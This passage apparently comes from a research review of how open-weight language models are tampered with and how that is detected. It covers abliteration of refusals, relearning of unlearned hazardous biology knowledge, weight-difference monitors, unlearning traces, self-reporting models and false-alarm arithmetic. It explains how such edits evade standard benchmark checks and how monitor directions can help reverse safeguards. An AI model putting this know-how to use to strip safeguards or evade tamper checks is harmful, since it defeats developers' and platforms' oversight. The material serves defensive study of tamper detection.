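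The hash column needs no experiment, because any change to the saved file changes the hash. The API column is based mostly on Chauvin and colleagues' graded edits, which included fine-tuning but not the edits in the other four rows. Their test could detect one gentle training step, so it would probably also detect an edit large enough to remove refusals or plant a trigger, but it could not identify which of these had happened.

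### Why abliteration passes the forget-topic test

Removing the refusal direction hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice answers on WMDP. Measurements by Epifantsev and colleagues suggest this was because the model's activations on multiple-choice questions had little along that direction to remove. When asked in open form, questions that the model usually refused produced activations with a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 to the refusal direction. In multiple-choice form, the same questions produced a similarity of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3-8B, which refused few questions in the first place.

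Given these figures, an activation scan that used multiple-choice prompts would find hardly any refusal signal, even in an intact model. Activation scans therefore need open-ended requests, which AMS and Hurtado's audit both use.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* found the same result in a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had already been unlearned with a variant of RMU. Blocking the model's refusal direction cut refusals from 98% to 0%, but its WMDP biology score did not recover, and the 95% interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Refusal and unlearning were apparently separate safeguards in this model. This was the only one of six unlearned models in which the post found a clean refusal direction, so other unlearning methods may behave differently.

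Both experiments blocked the direction in the activations, whereas abliteration deletes it from the weights. If the deletion covers every matrix that can write along the direction, the effect should be much the same.

Tests of general ability also fail to detect the edit. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports MMLU scores for six models with 8 to 32 billion weights, before and after removal of the refusal direction. The score changed by 0.7 points or less in five models and fell by 2.1 points in the sixth. A developer who repeated the standard check for unlearning, with WMDP and MMLU, would get nearly the same scores even though the model no longer refuses anything.

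Written answers may reveal more than ranking scores. After Proud and Fram abliterated their five defended film-director models, the models still ranked the true director first among four candidates in 94% to 99% of cases, compared with 100% before. But they wrote the correct name for at most 46% of the questions, compared with 57% to 61% for models without the defence. The contrast is partly due to the study's design, because Proud and Fram kept only attacks that left the ranking score above 90% and used different questions for the two tests.

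A weight-difference check responds to abliteration because deleting one direction gives an *E* of 1, however small the edit. In practice, flagging every model with an *E* of at least 0.5 caught 90% of Hurtado's abliterated models but also flagged 22% of the harmless ones. Thresholds set on other families wrongly flagged only 11% but caught only 72%.

Indirect evidence suggests that an API monitor would also detect abliteration. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and abliterated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model on a decision task unrelated to refusal. The original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, but the abliterated versions still decided differently, and their stated confidence fell in Gemma and rose in Qwen. The edit therefore changes answers to harmless prompts, which are what an API monitor sends. Nobody has reported how many such prompts a monitor would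 need, though a test based on log probabilities would probably need few.

### When harmless training brings the knowledge back

After harmless fine-tuning, the forget-topic test can be the more informative check. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* also describes training six unlearned models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The RMU model's score on WMDP biology rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%. Its MMLU score fell from 62.5% to 59.2%, so a general improvement cannot explain the gain.

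A tamper detector would find little to distinguish this copy from a harmless fine-tune. Its hash changes, but so does the hash of every fine-tuned model. An auditor who examined the weight difference might correctly conclude that somebody had trained the model on mathematics, and then approve it. The copy might also pass a scan for lost refusals. Only testing it on biology would show that the developer's main safeguard was gone, and the user who did the training might not know.

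The gain probably overstates the danger. After an earlier intervention, which blocked a direction in the activations, the RMU model began to get some questions right that it had previously got wrong. In the post's manual check of some of its written answers to those questions, only 40% gave reasoning that supported the correct option. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern. For gradient difference, the gain on WMDP is hard to interpret because MMLU also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%, which suggests that the training repaired a broken model.

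These checks should give much the same results for deliberate relearning, especially if the attacker uses harmless biology papers. It is unclear whether *E* would be high, because undoing an RMU edit could be close to a low-rank change, but ordinary fine-tuning also makes many unrelated adjustments. A simple experiment could settle this by comparing relearned copies with the released unlearned model and with harmless fine-tuned copies of it.

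Using the wrong reference could hide the edit completely. Hurtado's audit still worked despite an honest mistake about the reference for one abliterated Qwen model. A wrong reference may be a bigger problem with relearning, because relearning moves the model back towards its state before unlearning. If an uploader names that earlier version as the reference, the difference may look small and harmless.

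The earlier version is also a poor reference because unlearning itself can damage refusals. According to the same post, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 98% of harmful test prompts, but a version unlearned by training it to answer "I don't know" refused none. A scan for lost refusals could therefore flag the developer's own release as tampered with.

Format conversion produces the opposite mismatch from abliteration. AMS passes a compressed copy because its refusals are intact, but 4-bit compression can bring back text that the model had apparently forgotten. The weight-difference cell for this row is still a guess because Hurtado's 37 harmless models included no compressed ones, although compression is one of the most common changes people make to a downloaded model. In that set, merged models triggered false alarms somewhat more often (2 of 9) than ordinary fine-tuned ones (3 of 26), but the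 numbers are too small to establish a difference.

### WeightWatch on unlearned models

A few experiments have applied a detector to unlearning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran WeightWatch, their monitor of weight differences, on three published models from which other researchers had erased a topic. They compared each model with its version from before the unlearning, so the unlearning was the edit to be detected. They set the normal range using ordinary conversations that left out the erased topic, then asked questions about it.

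| Model | What its developers tried to remove | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHP | knowledge of Harry Potter | 86.00% | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 34.17% | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Circuit Breaker | harmful content, through representation rerouting | 89.17% | 95.42% | 0.90% |

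The monitor can thus often detect when a user has reached a subject that somebody tried to erase, even if nobody has specified the subject. In a separate audit, Zhong and Raghunathan examined the conversations that produced the most extreme values. Those from WHP were often about Harry Potter, and those from the other two models contained nonsense in reply to questions on erased topics. A person reading them could work out roughly what the developers had targeted.

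The low flag rate for RMU is surprising, because its edit should be concentrated in a few directions. WeightWatch probably found the right ones. When Zhong and Raghunathan removed them from the activations, the model recovered 76.92% of its biology performance and 38.61% of its cybersecurity performance, with little effect on MMLU. These figures are presumably shares of the performance lost to unlearning, since 38.61% of the original cybersecurity score would be worse than random guessing. If so, the biology score returned to about 56%. The flag rate was more likely low because many questions did not push the activations outside their normal range.

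Removing the directions worked less well on WHP, which may reflect a deeper edit. On the Circuit Breaker model, removing them and adding a short text to the prompt raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 9.6% to 82.08%. The weight difference that an auditor can use to detect an unlearning edit can therefore also help an attacker reverse it.

This limits who can safely use the method. If the original model was too dangerous to publish, the developer has to keep it private, so outsiders cannot calculate the difference. If the original is already public, outsiders can calculate it, but anyone who wants the erased knowledge can download the original. The method is most useful when the developer gives an auditor confidential access to both versions.

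### Traces of unlearning in a model's output

Outsiders may be able to tell that a model has gone through unlearning even without a reference. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained simple classifiers to distinguish original models from unlearned ones, using either the text of the replies or the activations from just before the model scores its next token. The classifiers identified unlearned models with over 90% accuracy even on questions unrelated to the forgotten topic, and larger models were easier to identify.

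The training material mixed WMDP questions with general questions from MMLU, and the models had been edited with RMU or NPO. Chen and colleagues report that the traces were especially clear in the activations. In Yi-34B, NPO visibly shifted the activations at the final layer, while RMU visibly shifted them at an earlier layer but not at the final one. This fits the two methods, since NPO works on the output and RMU on a few middle layers. A classifier trained on one model often worked on others.

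In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) were up to 99% accurate at identifying which texts a developer wanted a model to forget, across 258 unlearned models. An earlier version by Mou indicates that this accuracy depends on access to the weights, and that tests using only the model's replies were barely more accurate than guessing.

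An auditor could use such traces to check a developer's claim that it applied unlearning, but they are not evidence that the unlearning worked. RMU leaves a trace even though much of the biology knowledge remains in the weights, and a clumsy edit that damages the model's general behaviour may be the easiest to detect. The traces might be more useful to an attacker, because they identify models worth trying to restore. They come from the developer's edit, and none of these results shows that a classifier can recognise an unlearned model after someone has made it relearn the removed knowledge.

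### Models trained to report tampering

A developer can also try to build the detector into the model. Proud and Fram tested versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that they had trained to add a standard disclosure note when weight edits suppressed refusal. Such a model would need no reference or separate software, and whoever was using it would see the warning.

The researchers removed refusals from these models with eight low-rank fine-tuning runs, then merged the changes into bf16 weights. Rounding erased between 37% and 41% of the individual weight changes. To compare the merged and unmerged models, they had a larger model grade 200 replies to harmful requests. The number of compliant replies shifted by between −8 and +4, and none of the conclusions they defined in advance changed.

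These shifts are small enough to be due to chance. If half of the replies were compliant, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 200 would be about 5 percentage points, and the largest shift was 4. The comparison also mixed new results with stored ones and changed how the model ran, so it does not isolate the effect of rounding. Still, it shows how counts of changed weights can mislead. More than a third of the changes in the training program's fp32 weights are missing from the published file, and someone who saw so many vanish might wrongly expect the attack to have failed. Proud and Fram recommend testing the exact format that people will run.

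The counts measure compliance, not how reliably the models produced the note. The reporting behavior is also vulnerable because it is stored in the same weights that the attacker is changing, and an attacker who sees the note can train the model to stop writing it.

Another experiment by Proud and Fram suggests that training for one kind of edit may not protect a trained habit against another. They trained three models to refuse with the refusal direction blocked, and gave three others ordinary refusal training. Under abliteration, the first group kept between 89% and almost 100% of its refusals, and the second kept none. Eight steps of adversarial fine-tuning produced versions of all six models that refused at most 20% of the time and still wrote coherent replies.

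### How many flags are correct

A detector outside the model avoids that weakness, but its usefulness depends on how common altered models are. With 90% detection and 11% false positives, only about one flag in seven from Hurtado's combined audit is correct when 2% of uploads are abliterated. Suppose that the share is 5%, or 50 of 1,000 uploads. The audit then flags 45 of those and about 105 of the 950 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

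$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.90 \times 0.05}{0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.11 \times 0.95} \approx 0.30$$

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and π the share of uploads that are altered. About 70% of the flags are false alarms, even though the audit is right about nine uploads in ten.

The 30% share of correct flags is uncertain because the false positive rate comes from only 37 harmless models, and its 95% interval runs from 3% to 22%. About 61% of the flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 3%, and about 18% at a rate of 22%. For half of the flags to be correct at this base rate, the platform would need a false positive rate below 5%.

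A pass is more informative than a flag. Of the roughly 850 uploads that the audit does not flag, about 5 (0.6%) are abliterated. This figure covers only lost refusals, so the other 845 could include a model that has relearned harmful knowledge but still refuses.

A second test on the flagged models makes a larger share of the flags correct but misses more abliterated models. Suppose that reviewers send each flagged model a set of harmful requests, and that this confirms 90% of the truly abliterated models and 10% of the false alarms. About 41 correct flags and 10 wrong ones remain, so 80% are correct, but the number of abliterated models missed rises from 5 to about 10. The example also assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but a model that refuses little for some reason other than abliteration might fail both.

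### Combining the two

To combine unlearning with tamper detection, the developer has to test the unlearned model before release in the formats people are likely to run, including compressed ones, and keep the result for each question. It would then publish a signed hash and make the unlearned version available as the reference. If a copy matches the hash, the developer's results apply to it and nobody needs to repeat the tests. The results do not show how quickly someone could restore the knowledge.

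For a copy that does not match, a platform could run the weight and refusal checks first and send flagged models to a reviewer. It should also run the forget-topic test on every model descended from an unlearned one, even if the model passes those checks, because in the mathematics example biology knowledge returned after harmless training. Comparing the answers with the developer's question by question would make a partial return easier to see. A model that has been fine-tuned, merged and then compressed may need a separate comparison at each stage. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many such stages in different countries.

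A hash or a scan cannot take the altered copy away from whoever made it. Casper and colleagues note that nobody can monitor open weights centrally, and that users can easily switch off any filter supplied with them. A platform can refuse to host a tampered model, and a customer can stop using a service whose model has changed, but both depend on the attacker offering the model to someone else. An attacker who keeps the copy on a private computer is limited only by what knowledge the published weights lacked and how much work it takes to restore it.
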